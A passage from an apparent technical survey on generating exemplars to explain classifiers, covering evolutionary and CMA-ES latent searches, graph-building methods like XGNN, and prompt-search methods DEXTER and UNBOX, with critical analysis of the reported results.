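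*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) avoids the retraining. Its method is also called DiffEx, but it uses Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, with a tool that edits pictures according to short texts. A model that handles both images and language first lists attributes from general to specific, such as facial hair, then beards, then one style of beard. The method adds each attribute to a set of images, averages the classifier's scores, and follows only the branches with the largest effect. It needs no gradients from the classifier and works on whole scenes as well as single objects. In one case, adding a collar to a pet made the classifier much more likely to label it a dog.

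This generality has its own drawbacks. The method can only find attributes that are on the list and that the editing tool can draw. The edits also tend to change more than the intended attribute, so the classifier's score may change partly for other reasons. Fifty people rated how well each edit isolated the intended attribute, and the averages were 3.16 out of 5 for birds and 3.20 for faces.

Kazimi and colleagues argue that their method finds more attributes than StylEx, listing ten for retinas against StylEx's four. But the lists describe different classifiers. StylEx's list is for a classifier based on the MobileNet design, and theirs is for FLAIR, a model that matches retinal scans with expert descriptions. They also asked 35 people to pick the attribute that explained an edited picture of a bird. People were right 88.4% of the time with the new method and 76.5% with StylEx, but only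 the new method's pictures came with the name of the attribute. Neither comparison shows that the new method explains a given classifier more accurately.

### Building a graph one edge at a time

A generator can build candidates piece by piece, without a latent code. Chemists can describe a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a graph neural network can classify it. An edge is either present or absent, so gradient methods that adjust pixels a little at a time can't be applied directly. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to build exemplars from a single starting node, such as a carbon atom. At each step, the network chooses a node in the graph and connects it either to another existing node or to a new one from a list of allowed types.

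If g is the graph after a step, c the chosen class and n the number of classes, the reward for the step is

R = [p(c | g) − 1/n] + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B

The first term is the amount by which the classifier's probability for c exceeds chance. To calculate A, the method completes the graph ten times from its current state and averages the same quantity over the results, which rewards steps that help only later. B is negative if the graph breaks a handwritten rule, for example by giving an atom more bonds than it can form. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. If the total is negative, the method undoes the step. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities, so the classifier can be a black box.

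Yuan and colleagues first tested this on artificial graphs, with a classifier that separates graphs with a cycle from those without. Every "cyclic" exemplar contained a cycle, and no "acyclic" exemplar did. They then used MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The "mutagenic" exemplars contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutations. Chlorine was common in the "non-mutagenic" exemplars, but some "mutagenic" exemplars also contained it when the researchers started from other atoms. Someone who saw only the first set of exemplars could have concluded that the classifier treats chlorine as evidence that a molecule is non-mutagenic.

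The handwritten rules are a weak prior, and Yuan and colleagues say their generated graphs may not be real compounds. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) reports testing XGNN on another set of molecules, Mutagen. Of 40 generated graphs with at most six atoms, only one occurred anywhere in the dataset. The paper promotes a rival method that takes its patterns from real molecules, but the result is still striking for such small fragments.

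*GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows that unrealistic graphs can also get high scores from a classifier. A graph with almost every pair of nodes connected and a graph close to a simple chain both scored nearly 100% for "non-mutagenic". To avoid such graphs, *GIN-Graph* trains a GAN on real molecules and includes the classifier's score in its objective, so this generator is also tied to one classifier. It also discards any graph whose ratio of edges to nodes is more than three standard deviations from the average for its class. For non-mutagenic molecules, the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so the lower limit is 0.988.

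A connected graph without a ring has one edge fewer than it has nodes, so this filter rejects every such graph with fewer than 84 atoms. That removes the meaningless chains, but it would also remove a small ring-free group of atoms that the classifier does respond to.

Small recurring patterns are also less useful outside chemistry. *GnnXemplar* (2025) reports that explainers built on them have much lower fidelity when the classifier labels single nodes in a large network, because exact patterns rarely repeat there.

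### Checks before the search

Before steering a generator, one should look at its unsteered samples. A reasonable start is to draw 1,000 codes from the prior, turn them into samples, record the classifier's score for each and inspect a hundred by eye. This takes 1,000 model calls, about as many as four exemplars took on FER 2013. The inspection shows whether the samples look real and which features are common. If nine out of ten unsteered faces smile, a smile in an exemplar is weak evidence about the classifier.

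The scores show which classes the generator already covers. If one sample in 20 scores above 95% for "happy", random sampling will produce a happy exemplar about every 20 draws on average, and a search is hardly necessary. If none of the 1,000 samples scores that high for "surprised", the true share of such samples is probably below 0.3%. A search may still succeed, but its exemplars will come from a rare part of the generator's output and need closer inspection. The standard retina generator would have failed this check because all its samples were healthy.

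The check should also be repeated with codes like those the search starts from. Barbalau and colleagues draw each number in a starting code uniformly from −5 to 5. A VAE's training pulls codes towards a standard normal distribution, in which only about 5% of numbers lie outside the range −2 to 2, compared with 60% in the starting codes. The census generator's codes have four numbers, and all four lie within that range in 83% of draws from the standard normal but in fewer than 3% of the starting codes. Samples generated from standard normal codes can therefore look fine even if the generator works badly where the search starts.

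If the generator has an encoder, one can also reconstruct a few real examples of the class and compare the classifier's scores for the originals and the reconstructions. If a real surprised face scores 0.96 and its reconstruction scores 0.40, the reconstruction has lost something the classifier uses, and exemplars made with that generator may not show it.

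## Searching for exemplars without gradients

Once the checks above have shown what the generator can produce, the search for a code z that gives the target output can begin, guided only by the loss L of each candidate. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) measures the effort of such a search by the number of candidates it scores, and adds that any measure of performance must consider this number together with the result. Counting candidates suits exemplar synthesis because each model call may cost money or count against a limit.

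### The algorithm step by step

Barbalau and colleagues use an evolutionary strategy, with the same settings for faces, film reviews and census records:

1. Draw 50 starting codes, choosing each number uniformly between −5 and 5. Give each code a momentum vector of the same length, filled with zeros.
2. Turn each code into a sample, submit it to the classifier and calculate its loss. Keep the 10 codes with the lowest loss.
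3. Make two mutated copies of each kept code. For each copy, draw a random step v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 for every number. If the parent's momentum μ is not zero, replace v with 0.3μ + 0.7v. Add v to the parent's code, and store v as the copy's momentum.
4. Pool the 10 parents with the 20 copies, score them and keep the best 10.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until even the worst of the 10 kept codes has a loss below the threshold. Return the best one.

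The parents compete with their copies, so the losses of the kept codes can't rise from one generation to the next, as long as the classifier always gives the same sample the same scores. A code's momentum is the step that produced it. If the code survives selection, that step probably went in a useful direction, so the next step partly repeats it.

The published pseudocode and its accompanying text differ on step 5. Read literally, the pseudocode compares the threshold with the worst loss among all the candidates just scored, including those it discards. The text refers instead to the least fit exemplar in the population, and the version given here follows the text. In both versions, the search continues after finding its first acceptable exemplar. The same researchers later used a simpler search in *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020), which has no momentum, starts from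 codes between −3 and 3, and stops as soon as the best code passes or after ten generations.

### A search worked by hand

Suppose there are two classes, a code has two numbers, and G returns the code unchanged. The classifier gives the target class the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ + z₂))

and the other class 1 − p. With y = (1, 0), the loss is 2(1 − p)². Only the sum of the two numbers matters. The score reaches 95%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.005, when the sum is 2.94.

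| | Code | Sum | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.145 |
| After the first step | (1.1, 0.9) | 2.00 | 0.881 | 0.028 |
| After the second step, with momentum | (1.14, 1.44) | 2.58 | 0.930 | 0.0099 |
| After the second step, without momentum | (0.9, 1.5) | 2.40 | 0.917 | 0.0138 |

The first random draw is (0.6, 0.4). The starting code has no momentum, so the algorithm adds the draw unchanged. The loss falls from 0.145 to 0.028, and the copy's momentum is now (0.6, 0.4).

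The second draw is (−0.2, 0.6), which moves the first number the wrong way. Momentum turns it into 0.3 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.7 × (−0.2, 0.6) = (0.04, 0.54), and the loss falls to 0.0099. Without momentum it would have fallen only to 0.0138. The loss is still not below 0.005, so the search continues.

Momentum helps here because the second draw is less useful than the first. Had the second draw been (0.9, 0.6), momentum would have reduced the gain in the sum from 1.5 to 1.35. On average, though, momentum helps by making progress steadier. From (1.1, 0.9), 73% of steps with momentum raise the sum, compared with half of steps without it. The chance of reaching 95% on the next step hardly changes, at 9.1% without momentum and 9.7% with it.

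The example is much easier than a real search. About a quarter of all codes between −5 and 5 already score above 95%, so the full algorithm would usually stop before making any mutations.

### The comparison over 1,000 runs

Barbalau and colleagues compared their algorithm with gradient descent on the facial-expression classifier. They ran each method 1,000 times and counted a run as converged if it reached a confidence above 95%.

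| Method | Runs that converged | Average model calls | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 955 | 378 | 3.77 |
| Evolutionary strategy without momentum | 1,000 | 323 | 0.14 |
| Evolutionary strategy with momentum | 1,000 | 263 | 0.12 |

Gradient descent converged less often and took longer than Barbalau and colleagues' method, even though it had access to the weights. They present this as evidence that their method is more robust and faster, but the comparison is less favourable to the method than the table suggests.

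The result shows that having several starting points helps, but not that random mutations work better than gradients. The evolutionary strategy starts from 50 codes and immediately drops the worst 40, while a run of gradient descent follows a single code. Barbalau and colleagues say that gradient descent depends heavily on its starting point. If its 45 failures were due to unlucky starts, a second attempt from a new code would fail in about 4.5% of those cases, leaving about two failures in 1,000. One could also score 50 random codes first and start the descent from the best.

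Gradient descent took 31 times as long as the evolutionary strategy but made only 1.4 times as many calls, so most of the difference in time comes from the time per call rather than the search strategy. Each call took about 10 milliseconds with gradient descent and less than half a millisecond with the evolutionary strategy. According to Barbalau and colleagues, the evolutionary strategy is faster because it submits candidates in batches, which a graphics card processes in parallel, and because it doesn't have to propagate gradients back through the classifier and the generator. But gradient descent can also run in batches, by following many starting codes at once. And if an outside service charges per call or limits how often it can be called, the time on a graphics card matters much less than the number of calls.

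Gradient descent might get stuck on this loss because the gradient can become very small. In preliminary trials, it shrank from about 0.1 to about 0.00000001 in fewer than five iterations, so Barbalau and colleagues also added momentum to the descent. The hand-worked example has the same problem. When the sum is 1, raising it slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.21 per unit. When the sum is −20, the classifier is almost certain of the wrong class and the rate is only 0.000000008, so the descent barely moves. The evolutionary strategy uses only the order of the losses, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. This advantage disappears if the interface rounds its scores, because many poor candidates then tie.

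Someone with only query access can't use gradient descent, so simpler black-box searches are a more useful comparison. Adding momentum cut the number of calls from 323 to 263, or by 19%. The table has no figure for random sampling, which would need about as many calls on average as the search with momentum if one random face in 263 scored above 95%.

### Faster settings and the cost of a generation

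The supplement reports how the average number of calls changes when one setting varies and the others stay at their defaults. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs with a VAE. Keeping 5 codes instead of the default 10 reduced the average from 263 calls to 167, and making one copy of each code instead of the default two reduced it to 183.

Barbalau and colleagues explain the first result by saying that a smaller group concentrates on the most promising codes. The cost per generation suggests a different explanation. As written, the algorithm scores all 30 codes in every generation, although it already knows the losses of the 10 parents. If it stored those losses, it would need only 20 calls. Subtracting the 50 calls for the starting codes and dividing the rest by the cost of a generation gives the approximate number of generations:

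| Codes kept | Average calls | Calls per generation, re-scoring parents | Generations | Calls per generation, storing losses | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167 | 15 | 7.8 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 263 | 30 | 7.1 | 20 | 10.7 |
| 15 | 337 | 45 | 6.4 | 30 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 458 | 60 | 6.8 | 40 | 10.2 |
| 25 | 537 | 75 | 6.5 | 50 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 640 | 90 | 6.6 | 60 | 9.8 |

Keeping fewer codes doesn't reduce the number of generations. If anything, the search takes slightly more generations with 5 codes than with 10, but each generation uses half as many calls. This holds whether or not the published counts include the repeated scores. If they do, storing the losses would save about 71 of the 263 calls at the default settings.

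The obvious next step is to keep 5 codes and make one copy of each. If eight generations were still enough, this would take about 130 calls, even with re-scoring. The supplement changes only one setting at a time, so it doesn't show whether eight generations would be enough for this combination.

Storing losses is safe only if the classifier is deterministic. If the scores are noisy, a mediocre code that scored well once by chance would stay in the population as long as the algorithm kept using that score. Re-scoring the parents means the algorithm can drop such a code.

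The effect of momentum depends on its weight, which the 19% figure does not show. Without momentum, the search averaged 323 calls. A weight of 0.7 on the previous step lowered the average to 237, but a weight of 0.9 raised it to 408. Barbalau and colleagues attribute the slowdown to overshooting. Another possible cause, based on the formula, is that a weight of 0.9 shrinks the fresh draw to a tenth of its usual size, so the search can barely change direction.

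For the same reason, the 19% gain doesn't come only from remembering the previous step. At the default weight of 0.3, momentum also shrinks the fresh part of each step, from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.35. The run with noise of 0.7 roughly separates the two effects, because its fresh part is 0.49, almost the same as without momentum. That run took 278 calls, 14% fewer than the 323 without momentum, so most of the gain seems to come from remembering the previous step.

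Small differences between the supplement's results probably mean little. The averages for 40, 50 and 60 starting codes were 248, 263 and 251 calls, and it is hard to see why 50 should be worse than both 40 and 60. The best noise setting was 0.4, with 234 calls, but anything from 0.3 to 0.7 took fewer than 280. Someone with a new classifier could reasonably start with noise of about 0.5 and spend more effort on choosing how many codes to keep.

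### How far the search moves

The settings also determine how far an exemplar can end up from its starting code. Two starting codes of length l lie about 4.1√l apart on average, because each number is drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. A chain of seven mutations moves a code only about 1.3√l, and a chain of eleven about 1.7√l, unless selection strongly favours steps in the same direction. The final code is therefore usually much closer to its own starting code than to any other.

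The first selection therefore determines much of the result. The search adjusts the most promising of 50 random faces, and the results may keep the original pose, lighting or hair even if these don't affect the classifier. The ten final codes may also all descend from one or two of the starting codes, so ten faces with the same fringe from a single run are much weaker evidence about the classifier than ten from separate runs. To get ten exemplars, it is better to run the search ten times and stop each run when its best code passes.

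Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested how much the starting point matters in a much longer search. They searched for images that strongly excite individual units in image networks, using these units as stand-ins for neurons in the brain. Their genetic algorithm, a close relative of the evolutionary strategy, scored 10,000 images per search, and they ran it from ten sets of random starting codes for each unit. The final activations varied by less than 10%, and the images were similar but not identical. When they mixed the codes of two such images in equal parts, units in the later layers usually responded less strongly than to either original. The best images for one unit may therefore lie in several separate regions, with a single run finding only one of them.

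In the later layers, starting the search from the 20 real photographs that activated a unit most gave slightly better results than starting from random codes. Photographs from the middle or bottom of the ranking gave no improvement. Few people with query access will know the best photographs out of more than a million, so a random start is reasonable.

The same experiments show that a search can produce images that activate a unit much more strongly than real photographs do. For the "goldfish" unit in CaffeNet's output layer, the highest activation was 30.67 among 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 among all 1.4 million. The image from the search reached 72.42.

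### Estimating the gradient from scores

Query access doesn't rule out gradients entirely, because one can estimate them from the scores. The simplest way is to change one number in the code by a small amount h and see how the loss changes:

∂L/∂zᵢ ≈ [L(z + heᵢ) − L(z)] / h

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. In the hand-worked example, raising z₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.14466 to 0.14256, so the slope is about −0.21. The slope for z₂ is the same. This takes three calls, one for the original code and one for each number.

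Estimating a gradient numerically takes l + 1 calls to the classifier for a code with l numbers, and gradient descent needs a new estimate at every step. For a film review, whose code has 128 numbers, ten steps would take 1,290 calls. Barbalau and colleagues reject numerical gradients for this reason, and say that their own method reaches 95% confidence in fewer than l calls on average. That can't be true for the census records, where l is 4 and the starting codes alone take 50 calls, while a numerical gradient would take only five.

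Estimating the slope from small changes to the code would fail on the census classifier, because a random forest's score changes only when a feature crosses a value at which one of the trees splits. A small change to the code usually doesn't move any feature across such a value, so the estimated slope is zero. Sentences cause a similar problem, because the generator may write the same words after a small change to its code. Mutations with a standard deviation of 0.5 are more likely to produce a visible change.

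A cheaper estimate uses random directions instead of one direction per number. One draws q random vectors uₖ from a standard normal distribution, tries a small step η forwards and backwards along each, and averages:

g = (1/q) Σₖ uₖ [L(z + ηuₖ) − L(z − ηuₖ)] / 2η

The estimate takes 2q calls whatever the length of the code, but it becomes less accurate as codes get longer. On a smooth loss, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + l)). With 20 directions and a code of 512 numbers, the cosine is 0.19 and the angle is 79 degrees. A small step against g still lowers the loss, but only by about a fifth as much as a step of the same length against the true gradient.

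Natural evolution strategies work in a similar way. Xiao and Kreiman compared their genetic algorithm with these strategies and with a simple finite-difference method. Without noise, both gradient-estimating methods did better than the genetic algorithm in the later layers of CaffeNet, including the output layer, and worse in the early ones. With noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as either, and the finite-difference method often failed to find good images. Exemplar synthesis targets the output layer, so estimated gradients are worth trying when the classifier returns exact scores.

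### Covariance-matrix adaptation

The evolutionary strategy of Barbalau and colleagues always uses the same amount of noise in every direction. CMA-ES, short for covariance-matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adjusts both the amount and the direction as it goes. It keeps a normal distribution over codes, described by a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which gives the shape of the cloud of candidates. (This C is unrelated to the classifier.) In each generation, it draws λ candidates

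zₖ ~ m + σ · N(0, C)

and ranks them by loss. It then moves m to a weighted average of the best ones and updates σ and C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. If a long narrow valley runs through the loss, the cloud can stretch along it. According to Tanabe (2026), in *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, the default for λ is 4 + 3 ln l, rounded down. That makes 8 candidates per generation for a census record and 18 for a film review.

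CMA-ES also has an older relative of momentum, which its users call cumulation. It adds up successful steps over several generations. An application to the spectra of quasars, *Evolution strategies applied to the problem of line profile decomposition*, gives the formula

p ← (1 − c)p + √(c(2 − c)) · z

where z is the latest successful step and c lies between 0 and 1. With c = 0.7, the old path gets a weight of 0.3, as in the algorithm of Barbalau and colleagues, but the new step gets 0.95 instead of 0.7. This larger weight keeps the typical length of p constant when successive steps are unrelated, and so avoids the shrinkage described above. The two methods use the result differently. Barbalau and colleagues add it to the code, whereas cumulation changes the distribution from which later steps come. The quasar application reports that it helps most with small populations, where a single generation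 provides too little information.

The best evidence on gradient-free methods in a generator's code space comes from *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022). Wang and Ponce wanted to find images that excite neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, where an experiment allows only 1,000 to 3,000 images. Their generator, a GAN called DeePSim, takes codes of 4,096 numbers. They first tested 12 gradient-free methods on units in two image networks, with 3,000 calls per run, and scored each result as a share of the highest activation any method found for that unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70, compared with 0.14 for random sampling.

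In a second test, they used units from seven layers of AlexNet to compare several versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm that researchers had commonly used for this purpose. One version, diagonal CMA-ES, adjusts the noise for each number separately and ignores how the numbers vary together. Another, SphereCMA, is their own variant.

| Method | Output layer, no noise | Output layer, strong noise | All layers and noise levels | Seconds per run |
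|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 16.6 |
| CMA-ES | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 97.0 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| SphereCMA | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 25.4 |

The advantage also held for real neurons. In 12 experiments on two monkeys, a faster version of CMA-ES reached activations 44% higher than the genetic algorithm did.

The covariance matrix contributed almost nothing to this success. For a code of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, which 3,000 scores can't determine, so the algorithm uses a tiny learning rate for it. At the end of a run, the longest axis of the cloud of candidates was only about 0.1% longer than the shortest. Wang and Ponce attribute the good results to local search and to steps that shrink relative to the length of the code vector. The codes grew longer during a run while the spread of the candidates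 shrank slightly, so the average angle between two candidates in the same generation fell from 90 degrees to 29. SphereCMA drops the covariance matrix, keeps all codes at a fixed length and reduces the angle on a schedule. It did best when the scores had no noise.

For exemplar synthesis, this suggests choosing a version of the search by the length of the code. A census record's code has 4 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 10 separate entries, which a few hundred classifier calls can plausibly estimate. The matrix for a film review's code has 8,256 separate entries, and using the full matrix is unlikely to help within that budget. The diagonal version, or one that doesn't adapt the shape of the search distribution, makes more sense there.

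The results don't show that CMA-ES would need fewer than 263 calls on the facial-expression classifier. Wang and Ponce compared the highest activation reached after 3,000 calls, which favors methods that improve late in the search. A search for 95% confidence stops much earlier, and a population of 50 scattered codes may give it a better start than a single cluster. Wang and Ponce's genetic algorithm also differs from the strategy of Barbalau and colleagues. A direct comparison would be easy, since it requires only the same classifier, generator and threshold.

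Longer codes make all of these searches harder, but two methods from 2026 steer a diffusion model using only a classifier's output probabilities. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the image while the model removes the noise. *UNBOX* (2026) rewrites the text prompt.

### Signs of a failing search

The clearest warning sign is a loss that stops falling, and the value where it stalls can help explain why. With a single class as the target, a loss near 2 means that the classifier gives almost all its probability to one wrong class, and a loss of 0.5 can mean an even split between the target and one rival. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all seven emotions, the loss is 0.86. A search stuck near 0.5 has probably reached the border of the right class and may need only smaller steps, while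 one stuck near 2 should start again from new codes.

Software for CMA-ES can detect a stall automatically, but the default rules suit much longer searches. Tanabe describes a rule that stops the search when both the losses within a generation and the best losses of the last 10 + 30l/λ generations differ by less than 0.00000000001. For a code of 128 numbers, that period is 223 generations, or about 4,000 calls. Someone who expects to need 263 calls should set a stricter limit, such as restarting after ten generations without a clear improvement or after 800 calls.

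Another default rule stops the search if the best candidate in a generation and the one three quarters of the way down the ranking have exactly the same loss. On Tanabe's mathematical test functions, this rule was often among the first to apply. It could easily apply too early on a random forest, whose scores change in jumps, or on an interface that rounds its scores. Such a tie means that the candidates are too close together to get different scores, and larger mutations may restore the differences. Tanabe also found that two of the rules based on the loss often stopped a search that could still have improved.

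Near-identical exemplars are harder to interpret. They are normal within a single run, because the kept codes are often closely related. If separate runs with new starting codes also produce almost the same face, the generator may be able to draw only one kind of face that meets the target, or the classifier may accept only that kind. A second generator can help to decide between these explanations. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* ran parallel searches for the same neurons in two generators, each with its own optimiser. If both generators lead to the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of either one. Each generator needs its own settings, because the same amount of noise can change one generator's images slightly and another's completely.

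A search can also reach its target with codes far outside the prior. A code's squared length shows whether this has happened. For l-dimensional codes drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared length averages l with a standard deviation of √(2l), so for a film review it should be about 128, with a standard deviation of 16. The default starting codes of Barbalau and colleagues average 1,067, and the mutations are too small to bring them back to that range.

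The easiest remedy is to draw the starting codes from the prior, as the genetic search in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* does with 1,000 codes from a standard normal distribution. Later mutations can still move a code far from the prior, so one can add a penalty for length to the loss, much as Bayes-TrEx favours likely codes, or rescale every code to a length of √l after each mutation. Wang and Ponce recommend searching on a sphere because random codes with many dimensions almost all have about that length. In their own experiments, however, they set the length to 300 instead of 64, because longer codes give DeePSim's images more contrast and neurons respond more strongly to high-contrast images. The same choice might distort another generator's images, so it helps to look at a few samples of each length before choosing one.

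## Searching through text prompts instead of latent codes

Most of the searches described so far move through a generator's latent codes and return samples that someone still has to describe. Since 2025, several methods have instead searched through the text prompts given to an image generator. The generator draws a picture from a prompt, the classifier scores the picture, and the search revises the prompt. A successful search returns both pictures and a description of them. It can also use a general-purpose generator, so nobody has to train one on faces or birds first.

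Prompt search is slightly older. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts whose pictures a classifier gets wrong. To keep the pictures on topic, the algorithm also rewards their similarity to a text such as "a photo of a cat", measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Explaining a class instead requires prompts whose pictures the classifier assigns to that class.

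### DEXTER: choosing words with gradients

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, look for the words that best complete a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". One round of their method, also called DEXTER, works like this:

1. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence. In front of the sentence stands a soft prompt, a vector of 768 numbers that influences BERT's choices without being a word itself.
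2. The image generator Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence.
3. The classifier scores the picture. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the chosen class.
4. The gradient of the loss runs back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to the soft prompt, which is the only part that changes.

Picking one word from a list would normally block the gradient, so DEXTER uses a Gumbel-softmax, which picks a single word but still passes a gradient on. DEXTER needs no training images, but it does need the classifier's weights, so it can't explain a black-box classifier.

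The gradient that reaches the soft prompt is too weak to guide the search alone. DEXTER therefore stores the most successful word for each blank and adds a second loss that pulls BERT towards it. It scores each word by the average loss over all the pictures generated with it so far, so that one lucky picture doesn't determine the choice. When the prompt had several blanks, the classifier recognised about 12% of the resulting pictures without the stored words and 75% with them.

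Those percentages come from a test on 30 ImageNet classes with a version of ResNet50, a standard image network. For 15 of the classes, the network's five main features are all spurious, meaning that they appear with the class in the training data but don't define it, such as snow for a dog sled. For the other 15, all five features belong to the object. The researchers generated 100 pictures from each final prompt and counted how many the classifier put in the chosen class. They compared DEXTER's words with three other kinds of prompt, including captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier method that adjusts the numerical form of a prompt without turning it into words.

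| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |

Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage over prompting with the class name comes from the classes with spurious features. One would expect this if the classifier responds to surroundings that are missing from pictures generated from the name alone. But some of the low scores for class names may be due to the generator. The prompt "A picture of a puck" produced no recognised pictures, and "puck" has other meanings outside ice hockey.

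### People's judgements and the written reports

Carnemolla and colleagues also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. This study concerned units inside the network, and DEXTER searched for one word for each unit. Participants saw a real photograph, with a heat map marking the area that mattered to the unit, next to a picture generated by DEXTER or DiffExplainer. They then said what, if anything, the marked area and the generated picture had in common.

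Participants more often chose meaning or context for DEXTER's pictures, and shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's. They also chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The difference was only modestly statistically significant (p = 0.032), and each person gave several answers, which a standard chi-square test treats as independent. The pattern is still plausible because DEXTER, unlike DiffExplainer, has to express everything in ordinary words.

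DEXTER can also write a report on a class. It collects pictures that the classifier assigns to that class, one instance of GPT-4o mini captions them, and another turns the captions into a report, which must end with a conclusion about whether the class is biased. To test this, the researchers used FairFaces, a face photo dataset, to train two classifiers to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. The training data for one had equal numbers of men and women in each age group, while the data for the other overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one.

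All four reports, one for each combination of class and classifier, reach the correct conclusion, and participants rated them 4.0 out of 5 on average. However, the researchers told participants in the questionnaire which bias they had introduced or removed before asking whether the report identified it. In a blind test, participants would have had to pick out the biased classifier from the reports alone.

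The reports are also less specific than the verdicts suggest. For the younger group, the report on the biased classifier covers skin tone and idealised facial features before mentioning only a "slight focus" on men. Skin tone may be so prominent because the captioning instructions ask for people's ethnicity and age. A more direct test would be to count the men and women in the 50 pictures behind each report and compare the counts with those for pictures generated without the classifier's guidance.

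As a further check, the researchers added the main visual cues from DEXTER's reports on the 30 ImageNet classes to prompts containing the class names. The average number of recognised pictures rose from 64.7 to 81.1 out of 100. The 95% interval for the gain was 7 to 25. The number rose for 20 classes, fell for 3 and stayed at 100 for the other 7. For the snorkel class, adding "young individuals and sharks" raised the number from 41 to 94.

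Longer prompts alone probably don't explain this, because ChatGPT's descriptions did worse than the plain names. But a cue can help the generator as well as the classifier. Mentioning ice hockey raised the count for "puck" from 0 to 79, probably in part because it led Stable Diffusion to draw the right kind of puck. One could separate the two effects by taking a picture that contains both the object and the cue and removing only the cue. The 81.1 is also higher than the 75.4 for the words DEXTER found, so its search missed better prompts.

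### UNBOX: turning scores into instructions

*UNBOX*, published in March 2026 by a group that includes several of DEXTER's developers, describes a method of the same name that does not use gradients. The method uses only the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class. It starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image generator, produces one picture from the current prompt, and the classifier returns its score sₜ.

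A language model can't do much with a bare 0.0006, so UNBOX first compares the score with a moving average of earlier ones:

s̄ₜ₋₁ = αsₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)s̄ₜ₋₂

Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁

where α sets how much weight recent scores get. The trend T counts as "up" if it is above 0.0001, "down" if it is below −0.0001, and "flat" in between. UNBOX also calculates an intensity, which is the distance to a threshold of 0.01:

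Iₜ = max(0, 0.01 − sₜ)

The intensity determines whether the next change should be strong, moderate or tiny. A lookup table turns the trend and intensity into written instructions. Suppose the average so far is 0.0002 and the new picture scores 0.0006. The trend is up by 0.0004, but the score is still below 0.001, so the instructions describe confidence as improved but still very low, and recommend strong changes to the subject and context.

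A feedback agent reads these instructions and the current prompt and suggests edits, and an update agent applies those edits in a new prompt of at most 20 words. Both agents run on gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The written critique is analogous to the gradient, and the intensity to the step size.

UNBOX also shows the agents the last ten prompts and their critiques, so that they don't repeat an idea that has just failed. It stores every prompt that scores at least 0.01, splits it into words, and tests each meaningful word by generating an image from that word alone. The five words with the highest scores become the description of the class. For a dog sled, the description could include "husky", "snow" and "sled" even if the latest prompt mentions only one of them.

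These single-word tests are probably the most informative part of the method. If a picture generated from the prompt "waves" scores highly for "snorkel" and contains no snorkel, the classifier can give that score without one. Someone still has to look at the picture, because the generator may have added a swimmer with a mask.

The search scores each prompt on a single picture, though, and pictures from the same prompt vary. The classifier recognised only about 55 of 100 pictures generated from a final DEXTER prompt for "volleyball". A score in UNBOX may therefore fall because of an unlucky picture rather than a worse prompt. A latent search with a GAN or a VAE avoids this problem because the same code always gives the same picture.

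### UNBOX beside methods with more access

The researchers tested UNBOX on the same 30 classes as DEXTER, using an ordinary ResNet50 and ViT, a transformer-based classifier. They measured how close the five words were in meaning to the class name, to keywords from captions of training images, and to validation images of the class. They made the same comparisons for DEXTER and for CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which label units inside a network with words from a fixed vocabulary. Each cell below gives the result for ResNet50, then for ViT.

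| Method | Access needed beyond scores | Class name | Training captions | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | None | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

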